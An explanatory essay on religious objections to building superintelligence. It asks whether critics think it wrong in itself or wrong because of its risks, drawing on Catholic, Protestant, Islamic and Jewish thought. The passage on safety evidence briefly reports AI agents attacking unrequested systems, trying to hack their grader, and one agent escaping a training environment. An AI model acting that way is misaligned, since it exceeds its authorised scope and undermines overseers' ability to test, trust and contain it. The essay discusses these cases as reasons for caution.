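# Religious objections to superintelligence: wrong in itself, or wrong because of what it risks

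## What religious critics object to, and why their reasons matter

Religious objections to superintelligence are arguments, from scripture or the teaching of a religious body, against building artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some critics believe building it is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences (an intrinsic objection), while others believe it is wrong because of the harm it would or might cause (a consequence-based objection). Many believers hold both views and do not say which they would keep if they had to choose.

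In Britain, 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and seek an international agreement prohibiting it, according to *AI takeover*, a September 2026 report in the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now. Developers hope to show that they can build superintelligence safely. If they succeed, only the critics who object to the danger will have to reconsider, because the others object to building it whether or not it is safe.

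### What the word means, and how near the thing is

Definitions of superintelligence differ a little in how much they demand. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute, a US campaigning organisation, describes AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with over 71,000 signatures, requires AI to beat all humans by a significant margin on "essentially all" such tasks. A definition that says "most or all" covers both. Some people use the word far more loosely. Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, noted that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly he wanted to rebrand all artificial intelligence as "superintelligence". Under that usage, a ban would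 cover the chatbots people already have, and hardly any religious critic wants that.

Both of the institute's definitions concern what a machine can do and leave out consciousness, understanding and the soul, which many religious writers say no machine can have. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues that AI cannot become conscious as humans are (*AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, Christian Daily International, 2026). *Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement of 24 articles on AI, also denies that a machine can have a mind, though it grants that machines are "formidable" within their narrow fields and makes no predictions about engineering. Even if these claims are true, a machine with no inner life could still outperform every human at every cognitive task, so they do not show that superintelligence is impossible.

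People disagree about how near superintelligence is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters who want developers to pause, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and opposes a pause, wrote the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he sees AI passing human ability "in domain after domain". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. The biophysicist David Watts told Evangelicals Now that the inevitability of superintelligence is a "myth" resting on a materialist worldview.

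### Two believers, one ban

Suppose Ruth and Thomas belong to the same congregation and sign the same petition for a ban on superintelligence. Ruth signs because nobody knows how to control such a machine, and Thomas signs because he believes that no creature should make one. A count of signatures would not show this difference. If engineers later demonstrated control and convinced everyone, Ruth would lose her original reason for the ban, though she might find another, while Thomas's reason would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on control.

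Real critics are seldom as clear-cut as Ruth and Thomas. The evangelical leader Walter Kim, whom Hardin quotes, comes close to Ruth when he warns against a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Samuel sounds more like Thomas. Christian Daily International reports his warning that AI has revived an ancient human urge "to play God", though a warning about a motive falls short of a call for a ban. Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader and a signatory of the institute's petition, calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and also unnecessary. He may mean that it is immoral because it is dangerous, in which case a safe machine would meet both objections, or he may mean that it is immoral for a separate reason. Only asking him about a safe machine would settle which he means.

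### "Not yet" and "never"

A "not yet" is a prohibition that would be lifted if certain achievable conditions were met. A "never" is a prohibition with no conditions for lifting it, or only impossible ones. The Statement on Superintelligence is a "not yet", because it calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree on safety and the public strongly supports going ahead. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, uses both forms in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He sets similar conditions for developing superintelligence, but says that AI must never make lethal decisions.

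The word "never" does not reliably show whether a person thinks building superintelligence is wrong in itself or wrong because of its risks. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their objection is conditional, because OpenAI's reason for holding back would be gone if it were shown that people would keep control.

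It is also easy to mistake a permanent objection for a temporary one. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to precisely zero, though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. A believer who says "not until it is certain to harm no one" has therefore set a condition that no engineer can meet, possibly without noticing that it rules out superintelligence permanently.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. A critic who accepts that estimate and wants a ban until the risk is that low is still asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban.

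### What could count as evidence of safety

Safety evidence is any reason to believe that a system will do no harm, or that people can correct and stop it. It can come from several quite different sources, and a critic may accept one and consider another worthless.

The most familiar method is testing, in which evaluators put a system through many situations and record whether it does harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help judge whether the systems' aims match what people intended. The essay also describes an incident that gives good reason for caution about tests. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored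 their performance. If a system can tamper with its grader, a clean result may only mean that the tampering worked.

Good behaviour does not show that a machine is under control, since it might do no harm for years while nobody could have stopped it if it had begun to. OpenAI makes this point in its November post, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), saying that even if developers align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Evidence of control would have to show that people can see what the system is doing, change it and switch it off, and that they would actually do so. An off switch is little use if the company holding it has too much to lose by pressing it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from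 a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

Most believers will never read a test report or inspect a shutdown mechanism, so they will rely on what scientists say. That is presumably why the Statement on Superintelligence calls for "broad scientific consensus". No such consensus exists. Amodei believes superintelligence can be built safely, while Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align it.

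Religious thinkers also disagree about how far to trust the people closest to the technology. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist and a member of a Vatican working group on AI, told OSV News that those people know best what it can do and that others should respect their judgement. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the British organisation Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about their warnings because they came just as the companies' share prices looked shaky. Both men were talking about warnings, but Merrifield's doubt would presumably apply more strongly to reassurances from the same companies, which would profit from being believed.

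The Statement's other condition, public support, concerns consent and is not evidence of safety. The public could refuse a machine that every scientist thought safe, or welcome a dangerous one.

### Four ideas from scripture

The arguments in this debate rely on a few biblical passages, most of them in the opening chapters of Genesis, which Jews and Christians share.

In Genesis 1:26-27 God creates human beings in his own image. Christian theology has traditionally used this idea to say what sets humans apart, as Marius Dorobantu explains in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. *Image and Artifact* holds that the image belongs to every human being regardless of ability, that no artifact bears it, and that it does not consist merely in intelligence. The last claim matters because, if the image were simply intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any human would seem to have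 the largest share of it. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* raises the possibility, a minority option, that machines could have the image indirectly because their makers have it, and observes that humans would then lose their uniqueness.

**Idolatry** is giving a created thing the worship or trust that belongs to God. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths and cannot speak, and warns that those who make and trust them become like them. AI does speak, and *Image and Artifact* concludes that the temptation is now greater. It holds that the machine cannot become a god, but that people may treat it as one. Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026) expresses the same worry and ranks it above the fear that AI will wake up and rebel. The sin is committed by the person who worships. The builder is also guilty only if building the machine invites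 worship or is itself a kind of worship, and a critic has to argue for that separately.

**The Tower of Babel.** In Genesis 11, people who share one language try to make a name for themselves by building a city and a tower that reaches heaven. God remarks that nothing they plan will now be beyond them, confuses their language and scatters them. *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today's Tower of Babel*, written by a Christian technologist for Christianity Today in 2020, compares the story to AI. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, told Evangelicals Now that since Babel people have used technology to win fame and fortune and to find security outside God. *Image and Artifact* applies the story more narrowly, to the hope of escaping human limits by merging with machines. Readers who stress the builders' ambition find pride condemned in the passage, while those who stress God's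 remark find a worry about unlimited power, so the story can support either Thomas's view or Ruth's.

**Dominion.** Genesis 1:28 tells human beings to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over its living creatures. *Image and Artifact* reads the verse as permission to invent, computers included, but adds that dominion does not justify domination and that people should not make everything they can. The verse can also support the objection that handing the task of ruling to a machine would abandon a duty God gave to humans. Benanti's demand that AI remain a tool and never become a master resembles this objection, although he argues from human agency and does not cite the verse.

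### Whose words bind a tradition

A pope, a church convention, a Vatican adviser and a local pastor can all condemn superintelligence in the same words without committing their traditions to the same degree.

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Catholic Church and often addresses everyone else as well. The Second Vatican Council taught in the 1960s that Catholics owe a pope's official teaching a religious assent of mind and will, even when he does not claim to speak infallibly. How strong that assent should be depends on the kind of document, how often popes have repeated the teaching, and how they have phrased it. So even within one encyclical, a settled doctrine about human dignity carries more weight than a remark about current technology.

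Most Protestant denominations work differently. When the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passes a resolution, it records the opinion of the delegates at that year's meeting. Each congregation governs itself and may ignore the resolution. Joint declarations commit even fewer people, because a signature usually commits only the signatory, not the body he or she leads. For example, Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome in October 2025 and signed a call for AI to stay under human control, as reported in Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. *Image and Artifact* claims no official authority, presents itself "not as a final word" and asks those who disagree to weigh it against the Bible.

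Benanti's article is labelled as opinion, although its headline presents it as the thinking of the Catholic Church. He advises the Vatican, so the article is good evidence of what people near the pope are prepared to argue, but Catholics have no duty to agree with it. Benanti also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but his signature does not make the Statement a Vatican position.

A sermon has the smallest formal reach. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina, telling his church that "AI wants to be God". His authority is limited to his congregation of about 150, but his influence may extend further, since Higgins reports that pastors like him are becoming a political risk for AI companies.

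These differences also affect how easily a position can change. Hutchinson could preach the opposite next Sunday, and a convention could vote the other way at its next meeting. A pope who wanted to reverse a predecessor's "never" would have to explain how the new teaching agreed with the old.

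## What makes an objection intrinsic

When biologists began moving genes between species to make new crops, some opponents feared toxic food and damaged ecosystems, while others thought the technique wrong even if the food was safe. The philosopher Gary Comstock argued against the technology for years, changed his mind, and then sorted the arguments he had once found persuasive. His *Vexing Nature?* (2000) calls an objection extrinsic if it concerns the harm that modified crops may do, and intrinsic if it condemns the process of making them as "objectionable in itself". Peterson's *Ethical Evaluation of New Technologies* (2008) similarly defines an intrinsic objection as the claim that a technology is wrong regardless of the results. An extrinsic objection to superintelligence is therefore one based on its consequences.

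Comstock considers intrinsic objections more powerful than extrinsic ones. If an intrinsic objection is sound, he writes, people should not make genetically modified crops, "full stop", whatever benefits they give up. Comstock (2001), in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, argues that fears of harm cannot by themselves justify even a moratorium, because the harm may prove small and the benefits larger, and nobody can find out without research and field trials.

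That argument assumes a trial that people can survive and learn from. After a failed crop trial, farmers and regulators can still study what went wrong. Someone who fears that the first uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone cannot accept building one as a test. So a consequence-based objection may justify a moratorium on superintelligence even if Comstock is right about crops.

### Why Comstock rejected the intrinsic objections

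Comstock lists fourteen versions of the intrinsic objection, most of them attempts to explain why genetic engineering is unnatural, and finds none of them convincing. Often he asks whether the objector would apply the same principle elsewhere. He argues that if it is wrong to take a power that humans have never had, then inventing farming, which made cities and writing possible, was wrong. Similarly, if genetic engineering degrades life by making it a commodity, then selling a pig degrades life too.

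Other versions of the objection apply to only part of the technology. A Jew who extends the laws against mixing kinds to genes might object to putting a gene from an unclean animal into a clean one, but would not object to moving a gene between two soybean plants of the same variety. Comstock answers the charge of playing God by saying that Jews and Christians disagree about which activities God reserves for himself. He was a practising evangelical who chaired his church's council, and he says people in his own tradition think God approves of invention.

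He also argues that a rule meant for one religious community cannot be the basis of public policy for everyone, which he calls the "confessional problem". This limits what a state may enforce, but it doesn't show that the believer is mistaken. A critic could accept this limit and still think that building superintelligence is wrong in itself.

The demand for consistency also shows only that the objector must give up one of two beliefs, not which one. Comstock mentions the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks people have already gone too far in treating nature as a machine. Anyone who agrees with Kass can reply that there may be something wrong with the pig market too.

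Several of the fourteen objections are hard to classify by their wording. One condemns genetic engineering as unnatural because it harms creatures that can feel, and Comstock replies that the word "unnatural" adds nothing to the worry about suffering. Another condemns it for disrupting the "integrity, beauty, and balance of creation". Comstock points out that this could be a prediction about damage to ecosystems, which would make it extrinsic, or a complaint that engineers fail to respect nature's own worth, which would make it intrinsic. Comstock puts arrogance on his intrinsic list, whereas Peterson puts hubris among the risks to human well-being, since overconfident people underestimate the damage they can do.

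### The safe-machine test

A better test is to imagine the harm gone and see what remains of the objection. Plant scientists once did something like this in practice. *The Moral Difference Between Intragenic and Transgenic Modification of Plants* (Myskja, 2006) describes a strawberry modified with only strawberry genes to resist grey mould. In a Norwegian survey that the paper cites, 75 percent of respondents agreed at least partly that moving genes within a species is more acceptable than moving them between species. For most respondents, then, crossing between species was at least part of what was wrong with genetic modification.

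The safe-machine test is a thought experiment. The objector completes the sentence "Building superintelligence is wrong because...", then supposes that the machine is certain to do no harm and that its builders know this. If the reason still applies, the objection appears to be intrinsic. Otherwise, it was based on consequences.

We have to suppose that the machine is certain to be safe, not just that it happens to do no harm. Builders who risk everyone's lives act wrongly even if no one gets hurt, but they do so because of the danger. If the machine is certain to be safe, that objection no longer applies.

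Some people object that superintelligence will escape us. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* quotes a similar warning, that artificial general intelligence could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". Most people who say this would have nothing left to fear if the machine were certain to do no harm. A few might still object that nobody could stop it, which would be a domination objection.

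The objection that superintelligence "makes a rival to God" is harder to classify. In January 2025 the Vatican warned, in a passage of *Antiqua et Nova* quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that by turning to AI as an "Other" greater than itself humanity "risks creating a substitute for God". Making the machine harmless would not remove this worry, and one that cured diseases and never hurt anybody might be easier to worship than a dangerous one. If the critic means that building such a machine is itself an attempt to rival God, the objection is intrinsic. If the critic is predicting that people will come to worship it, the objection concerns a consequence, although a spiritual one, and evidence about how people treat such machines would be relevant.

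The test is inconclusive for Benanti's insistence that AI must never become a master until he says whether rule by a kind machine would count as a harm.

The last sample is "Humanity must never be surpassed." Pope Leo XIV writes in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", as quoted in Commbox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*. In lectures kept in the Gifford Archives, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright separated the result of an act, which must come about for the act to have been done at all, from its consequences, which the act then causes. If I open a window, the result is an open window, and a cold room may be a consequence. A superintelligence by definition outperforms all humans, so if "surpassed" means outperformed, being surpassed is the result of building one. Making the machine safe changes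 only the consequences, so it doesn't answer the objection.

It is less clear whether Leo's sentence expresses that objection. He wrote it while criticising people who treat human limits as defects to overcome. A Christian who thinks that human worth doesn't consist in intelligence could also deny that a cleverer machine surpasses humanity in any way that matters.

### Where the test misleads

An objector may refuse the supposition and say that a safe superintelligence is impossible. Usually they mean that, because of the limits of engineering or human nature, nobody will ever build one or could ever be sure of having done so. The supposition still makes sense, just as people can ask what they would do with a billion pounds they will never have. The objection is still about consequences, even though the objector expects never to see evidence that would answer it.

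A critic may make the stronger claim that a mind superior to ours in every way is by definition one we cannot check, and that anything we cannot check is already unsafe. For this critic, "safe superintelligence" is a contradiction in terms, like "painless torture", so there is no such case to ask about. The test cannot classify this objection, and the useful question becomes whether the critic's definition is right. Superintelligence as the Future of Life Institute defines it isn't obviously uncheckable, because a machine could be better than every human at chess, law and physics and still have a working off switch.

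An objection can also pass the test without being intrinsic. Benanti complains that data workers and local communities bear the material costs of AI, and that it consumes large amounts of energy, water and rare minerals. This complaint would stand if a company exploited its workers while building a harmless machine, but it is still about harm, and a company could answer it by paying its workers well. The test should therefore also suppose that building the machine harms nobody.

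Myskja's work suggests a more serious difficulty, which is that supposing the machine harmless may remove the very thing the objector considers wrong. According to Myskja, ordinary people who say that scientists are playing God or meddling with nature object to "the overestimation of control" implicit in the technology, and species are not their main worry. Such a person might object to superintelligence because its builders think they can control what they cannot. If we imagine a machine certain to be harmless, we imagine that the builders were right, so nobody has overestimated their control. The test would then classify the objection as consequence-based, and the objector could fairly protest that the test had assumed the fault away.

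Myskja says that nature is something we "cannot and should not" control completely. If control were certain, the "cannot" would no longer apply, but the "should not" still would, because someone who thinks humans ought to leave some things uncontrolled will think so however skilled humans become. An objector who complains of arrogance has to decide whether they mean that humans cannot have complete control or that they should not have it.

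Arrogance is also a trait of people, and some ethicists judge acts by the character they express. According to Peterson, the philosopher Ronald Sandler opposes most genetically modified crops partly because they foster hubris, but supports "golden rice", a variety engineered to supply vitamin A, because it serves compassion and justice without conflicting with humility. This objection doesn't depend on predicting damage, and it doesn't condemn all genetic engineering. A critic of superintelligence who reasoned like Sandler would ask who was building it, for what purpose and in what spirit.

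### Midgley's case against separating act and consequence

The philosopher Mary Midgley (2000) thought it misleading to divide objections into intrinsic ones and ones about consequences. She holds that separating an act from its consequences distorts both, because the harm a wrong act does is often connected with what is wrong with it. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity*, she also defends the "yuk factor", the disgust many people feel at new biotechnology, because such a feeling sometimes comes from a legitimate objection that people need time to put into words. Once they have, they can weigh the objection and endorse or dismiss it.

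If a man secretly reads his wife's letters and she finds out, she will stop trusting him, because what he did was already a breach of trust. In the same way, a critic who calls the builders of superintelligence arrogant and also predicts that they will lose control of it may be making a single objection, since arrogance leads people to build things they can't control. This would explain why religious critics so seldom say whether they object to the act or the danger, since they may not see the two as separate.

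Midgley is right that the two are often connected, but one can occur without the other. If the wife never finds out and the marriage is as happy as before, most people would still say that the husband wronged her. That answers the question Midgley thought misleading. The critic of superintelligence can answer it too, though perhaps with less confidence.

Her view suggests a role for safety evidence that a simple division between intrinsic and risk-based objections leaves out. If harm tends to come from what is wrong with an act, then years of safe operation would be some evidence against the charge of arrogance, because they would suggest that the builders understood what they were doing. They would not settle the matter, just as an undisturbed marriage does not clear the husband.

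### Object, intention and circumstances

Catholic moral theology divides an act into three parts. In *Veritatis Splendor*, an encyclical on the foundations of morality, John Paul II (1993) calls them the object, the intention and the circumstances. The object is what the person chooses to do, the intention is the further purpose, and the circumstances include the consequences the person can foresee. He borrows an example from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas of someone who robs to feed the poor. The object is robbery, and the good intention of feeding the poor does not make it right.

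The object of an act is more than a physical event. A surgeon and an attacker might make the same cut in the same place, but they are doing different things. John Paul II says that identifying the object requires taking "the perspective of the acting person". *Locating Right and Wrong*, a defence of the encyclical in Crisis Magazine, rejects the charge that the pope confused the object with the physical event.

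John Paul II teaches that some kinds of act are intrinsically evil, meaning that no intention or circumstance can justify choosing them. Consequences can make such an act less grave but cannot make it good. He quotes a list from the Second Vatican Council that includes genocide, torture and slavery.

Engineers who build a superintelligence presumably see themselves as choosing to make a machine that does cognitive work better than people can, and nothing in that description resembles torture or slavery. A critic who calls building it intrinsically evil must argue that the engineers are knowingly doing something else, such as making a substitute for God. Few engineers would accept that description of their work. Their denial doesn't settle the matter, since a thief may say he is only borrowing, but the critic would have to show that the engineers know, at some level, that this is what they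 are doing.

Whether an objection is intrinsic can depend on how it describes the act, as Benanti's wording shows. He calls the prospect of building "uncontrollable systems" morally unacceptable. Engineers who build a machine they know they cannot control are knowingly building an uncontrollable one, so the danger is arguably part of the act's object and not just a circumstance. The objection could then be intrinsic and still be answered by evidence of safety, because engineers who could control their machine would be performing a different act, to which the objection would not apply.

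Another kind of objection is to the builders' intention. If they are trying to become like gods, as in some readings of Babel, their pride is wrong even if the machine is harmless, so the safe-machine test would make the objection look intrinsic. But the objection applies only to builders who act from pride, and gives no reason to stop someone who humbly builds the same machine to cure diseases.

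In Catholic moral teaching, most consequence-based objections concern an act's circumstances. Catholics who make them need not claim that building a superintelligence is intrinsically evil, because circumstances can make an act wrong even when its object is good. John Paul II says that responsibility requires people to consider the good and evil that will result from what they do.

### The proportionalists and the pope's reply

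John Paul II was arguing against a school of Catholic theologians known as proportionalists, whose prominent members included Joseph Fuchs and Richard McCormick. They held that nobody can judge an act without considering its foreseen effects. On the pope's account of their view, life, health and property are "pre-moral" goods, and an act is right or wrong according to the proportion of its good and bad effects on these goods. Whether the person is good is a separate question, which depends on loyalty to moral values such as justice and the love of God and neighbour. It follows that no one can state a rule that forbids a kind of behaviour in every possible case.

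Killing is a good case for the proportionalist. Soldiers, murderers and people defending themselves all kill, and most Christians condemn only some of them. A proportionalist will say that the rule against murder seems to have no exceptions only because "murder" means killing without a good enough reason, and that judging whether a reason is good enough involves looking at effects. On this view, anyone who calls a killing murder has already weighed its effects.

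If the proportionalists are right, there can be no intrinsic objection to building a superintelligence, at least in the strict Catholic sense. A theologian might still strongly oppose building one, but the objection would rest on its effects on people, so evidence that it was safe would always be relevant.

The pope gives two main replies. One is that people are responsible for the kind of act they choose, even when they choose it for a good purpose. He cites St Paul's condemnation of those who would do evil so that good may come. A proportionalist can accept Paul's rule but answer that it applies only after people have settled whether an act is evil, which is the point in dispute.

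His other reply is that nobody can work out all the good and bad effects of an act or say clearly how to compare them, so no absolute duty could rest on such a calculation. This is true, but it is a weaker objection to proportionalism than it seems, because proportionalists don't believe in absolute duties of this kind. It is a better argument against confidence in such calculations. Anyone who says that the benefits of superintelligence will outweigh its dangers, or that they won't, is making the kind of calculation the pope thought impossible.

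The encyclical didn't end the dispute. According to a review reproduced on Opuslibros, Joseph Selling, Louis Janssens and Bernard Hoose argued in the collection *The Splendor of Accuracy* that John Paul II had misunderstood the theology he condemned. Defenders take his central teaching to be that some moral rules have no exceptions, as Finnis (2015) writes in *Veritatis Splendor*, an essay named after the encyclical.

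### Forbidden in itself, and forbidden for another reason

Muslim jurists draw a distinction that sounds almost identical to Comstock's. *Categorization of haraam into muharram lithaatih and muharram lighayrih* (2017), from the Qatari website IslamWeb, explains that some things are forbidden in themselves and others for an external reason. The medieval jurist Ibn al-Qayyim gives injustice as an example of something forbidden because of the evil in it. Buying and selling after the call to Friday prayer is forbidden only because it leads to an evil, and trade is lawful at other times.

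The two kinds of prohibition also differ in what can lift them. The modern jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli says that only necessity permits what is forbidden in itself, as when a starving person eats pork. A need is enough to permit what is forbidden for another reason, provided that the benefit outweighs the harm. A jurist who thought superintelligence forbidden only because it leads to harm could therefore consider the diseases it might cure. If the jurist thought it forbidden in itself, its supporters would have to show necessity, not just a large benefit.

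An intrinsic objection concerns what makes an act wrong, while an absolute prohibition is one that nothing can outweigh, and a person may hold either without the other. Islam forbids pork in itself, but a starving Muslim may eat it. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Halal o Haram* reports that all schools of Islamic law, Sunni and Shiite, suspend prohibitions when life is in danger. A sound intrinsic objection therefore would not by itself justify a permanent ban, though Comstock supposed it would.

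Jurists do not apply the terms uniformly. Ibn al-Qayyim writes that what is forbidden in itself is never permissible, which contradicts al-Zuhayli unless the two have different examples in mind. A necessity that excuses eating pork is much easier to imagine than one that excuses injustice. *Fıkıh usûlünde haram ligayrihî kavramı ve hukukî neticeleri*, a Turkish dissertation on the subject, finds that no one has clearly defined "forbidden for another reason".

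An act can be forbidden in itself partly because of the harm it does. Injustice, for example, is forbidden in itself, and it is evil largely because of what it does to the people who suffer it. A jurist who condemned superintelligence as an injustice to the people it would displace or rule would call it forbidden in itself, but his objection would not apply to a machine that wronged nobody.

### The Torah and its safeguards

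Jewish law separates what the Torah forbids from what the rabbis later forbade to keep people from breaking the Torah. The twelfth-century jurist Maimonides explains the difference in his law code (*Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*, on Sefaria), using the Torah's rule against cooking a kid in its mother's milk. Jewish tradition understands this as a ban on cooking or eating the meat of any domestic or wild animal with milk. The ban doesn't cover poultry, but the rabbis forbade poultry with milk too, because they foresaw people extending the exception. If chicken were allowed because the verse doesn't mention it, someone would allow venison for the same reason. Others would then allow beef, then goat in cow's milk, and finally goat in the milk of any goat except its mother.

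Maimonides requires a court that makes a precautionary rule to say that it is a precaution. If the court told people that the Torah itself forbids chicken with milk, it would break the commandment not to add to the Torah. Religious leaders who oppose superintelligence as a precaution, but tell their followers that it is wrong in itself, do something similar. Their followers will have no reason to reconsider when the danger changes, and may feel deceived if their leaders do.

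Whether a rule is Torah law or rabbinic law matters in doubtful cases, since a classical principle found in Sefaria's *Rabbinic Goldilocks* is to follow the stricter opinion on Torah law and the more lenient one on rabbinic law. A protective rule can rest entirely on consequences and still remain in force after the danger that prompted it has passed, or where no harm is likely. Maimonides says that once such a safeguard has spread throughout the Jewish people, even a greater court cannot repeal it, though any court may suspend it for a time.

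Torah law also includes rules based on consequences. Deuteronomy 22:8, for example, requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. The division between Torah and rabbinic law depends on who made a rule, which is a separate question from why it was made.

### Whether "God forbids it" is an intrinsic objection

Many believers would say that superintelligence is wrong because God forbids it. Plato raised the general difficulty in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If God forbids superintelligence because it is wrong, believers can infer from the command that something is wrong with it, but not what. The reason could be the danger, as it is with the command to build a parapet around a roof, or something that would remain if the danger were gone.

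If superintelligence is wrong only because God forbids it, there is no further reason to look for. Judaism calls this type of commandment a *gezerat ha-katuv*, or "scriptural decree". *Two Concepts of Gezerat Ha-Katuv*, Lorberbaum's study of Maimonides, describes one sense of the term as a commandment without a rationale. An objection based on such a decree would pass the safe-machine test, since the machine's good behaviour has no bearing on whether God has forbidden it. Strictly, the objection isn't intrinsic, because the wrong lies in disobeying God, and the same act would be innocent if God withdrew the command. But it works like an intrinsic objection in that safety evidence wouldn't change the believer's mind, though an argument about what God has commanded could.

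Comstock observed that no scripture mentions genetic engineering, and none mentions superintelligence either. Unless believers claim a new revelation, they have to derive the prohibition from a more general command, and the kind of objection depends on how they do it. One believer may reason that God forbids idolatry and that building a superintelligence is idolatry. Another may reason that God forbids endangering innocent lives and that a superintelligence would endanger them. Both can truthfully say that God forbids building one, but the second argument relies on a premise about danger, which engineers could show to be false.

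## Arguments that building it is wrong in itself

No scripture mentions superintelligence, so critics who think building it is wrong in itself have to argue that it is an example of something scripture does condemn. Most say that the builders are taking a power that belongs to God, making an idol, allowing a machine to surpass humanity, or acting from pride.

Three questions help in assessing each argument. Does it apply to building the machine, or only to worshipping or relying on it? Does it apply only to superintelligence, or would it also rule out calculators, medicine and having children? Does it still work if machines have no minds? The third question matters because many of the critics who make these arguments also say that AI only imitates thought.

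### Taking what belongs to God

Joanna Ng, a former IBM researcher with 44 patents, wrote the Christianity Today essay that compares superintelligence to Babel. She holds that God is the Creator and human beings are creatures, and that any attempt to defy this order is off limits. She has in mind a "singleton", a single machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it. With the unstated steps filled in, her argument is roughly this:

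1. It is wrong for a creature to take what belongs to the Creator.
2. Making a mind, or a power without limits, belongs to the Creator alone.
3. People who build a superintelligence are trying to make such a mind or such a power.
4. So building a superintelligence is wrong.

The rule against taking God's place is hard to apply, as Comstock pointed out about genetic engineering. *‘Playing God’ and ‘Vexing Nature’* (Kirkham 2006) discusses the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick, who thinks that even people who agreed that God's will is sacred would have great difficulty finding out what it is. Kirkham adds Plato's point that those who claim to know God's will are themselves playing God. A critic can reply that a boundary may be vague in places and still have clear cases on either side, just as people know Everest is a mountain without being able to say how high a hill must be to count as one.

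A more important question is whether making a mind belongs to God alone, given that parents do it all the time. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, made this comparison in 1950 in reply to the objection that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to human beings. He argued that people who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, since both would only be providing a home for a soul that God had made. Chadwick mentions a related reply, that God creates out of nothing, whereas genetic engineers only rearrange what already exists. AI engineers likewise rearrange silicon and human writing.

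A defender of the argument can answer that God told people to have children, that parents do not design their children's minds, and that even rearranging materials can overstep a limit. These differences are real, but a command to have children does not forbid making other kinds of mind, so the defender still needs a reason to think God kept that power for himself.

Ng's worry about an all-powerful singleton avoids the comparison with parents, but it has another problem. In LMU's interview *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones*, the theologian Christoph Heilig says that people talk of superintelligence as all-knowing and all-powerful, but that this does not match theology's conception of God. A machine that outperformed every human would still need electricity and could still be wrong, and believers would say that it depended on God for its existence, like everything else.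 Nobody can take omnipotence from God. A critic might reply that a pretender to the throne commits treason even if he cannot win it. That seems right, but his crime is claiming the throne, so the objection would apply only to builders who claim, or want, to make something godlike.

Some technologists do talk as if they are building a god. Asked whether God exists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered "not yet", as Michael Hanby recalls in Catholic World Report's *The Artificial God*. The technology entrepreneur Bryan Johnson has said that "we are creating God", a remark that the American pastor Douglas Wilson quotes in *AI-dolatry*. To condemn builders who don't talk this way, a critic has to point to something about the machine itself.

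If the argument worked, the builders would be doing wrong even if no one worshipped or relied on the machine. It would not rule out calculators or medicine, and Ng wants people to use AI to heal the sick. But the argument does not fit superintelligence exactly. Its claim about minds would rule out an artificial mind no more intelligent than a mouse's, yet allow a superintelligence that had no mind. Its claim about unlimited power would allow a superintelligence that people could switch off.

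### If machines have no minds

Ng doubts that anyone can do what she condemns. She writes that the human spirit "is not within the reach of AI", and she wonders whether superintelligence is "another project of humanity waiting to fail". Benanti says that an algorithm "cannot possess the breath of life" and that computation alone probably cannot produce subjective experience. The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" in the passage of *Antiqua et Nova* that Willison quotes. If they are right, it is hard to see what the builders have taken from God, just as a sculptor who makes a lifelike wax man has not taken God's power to create men.

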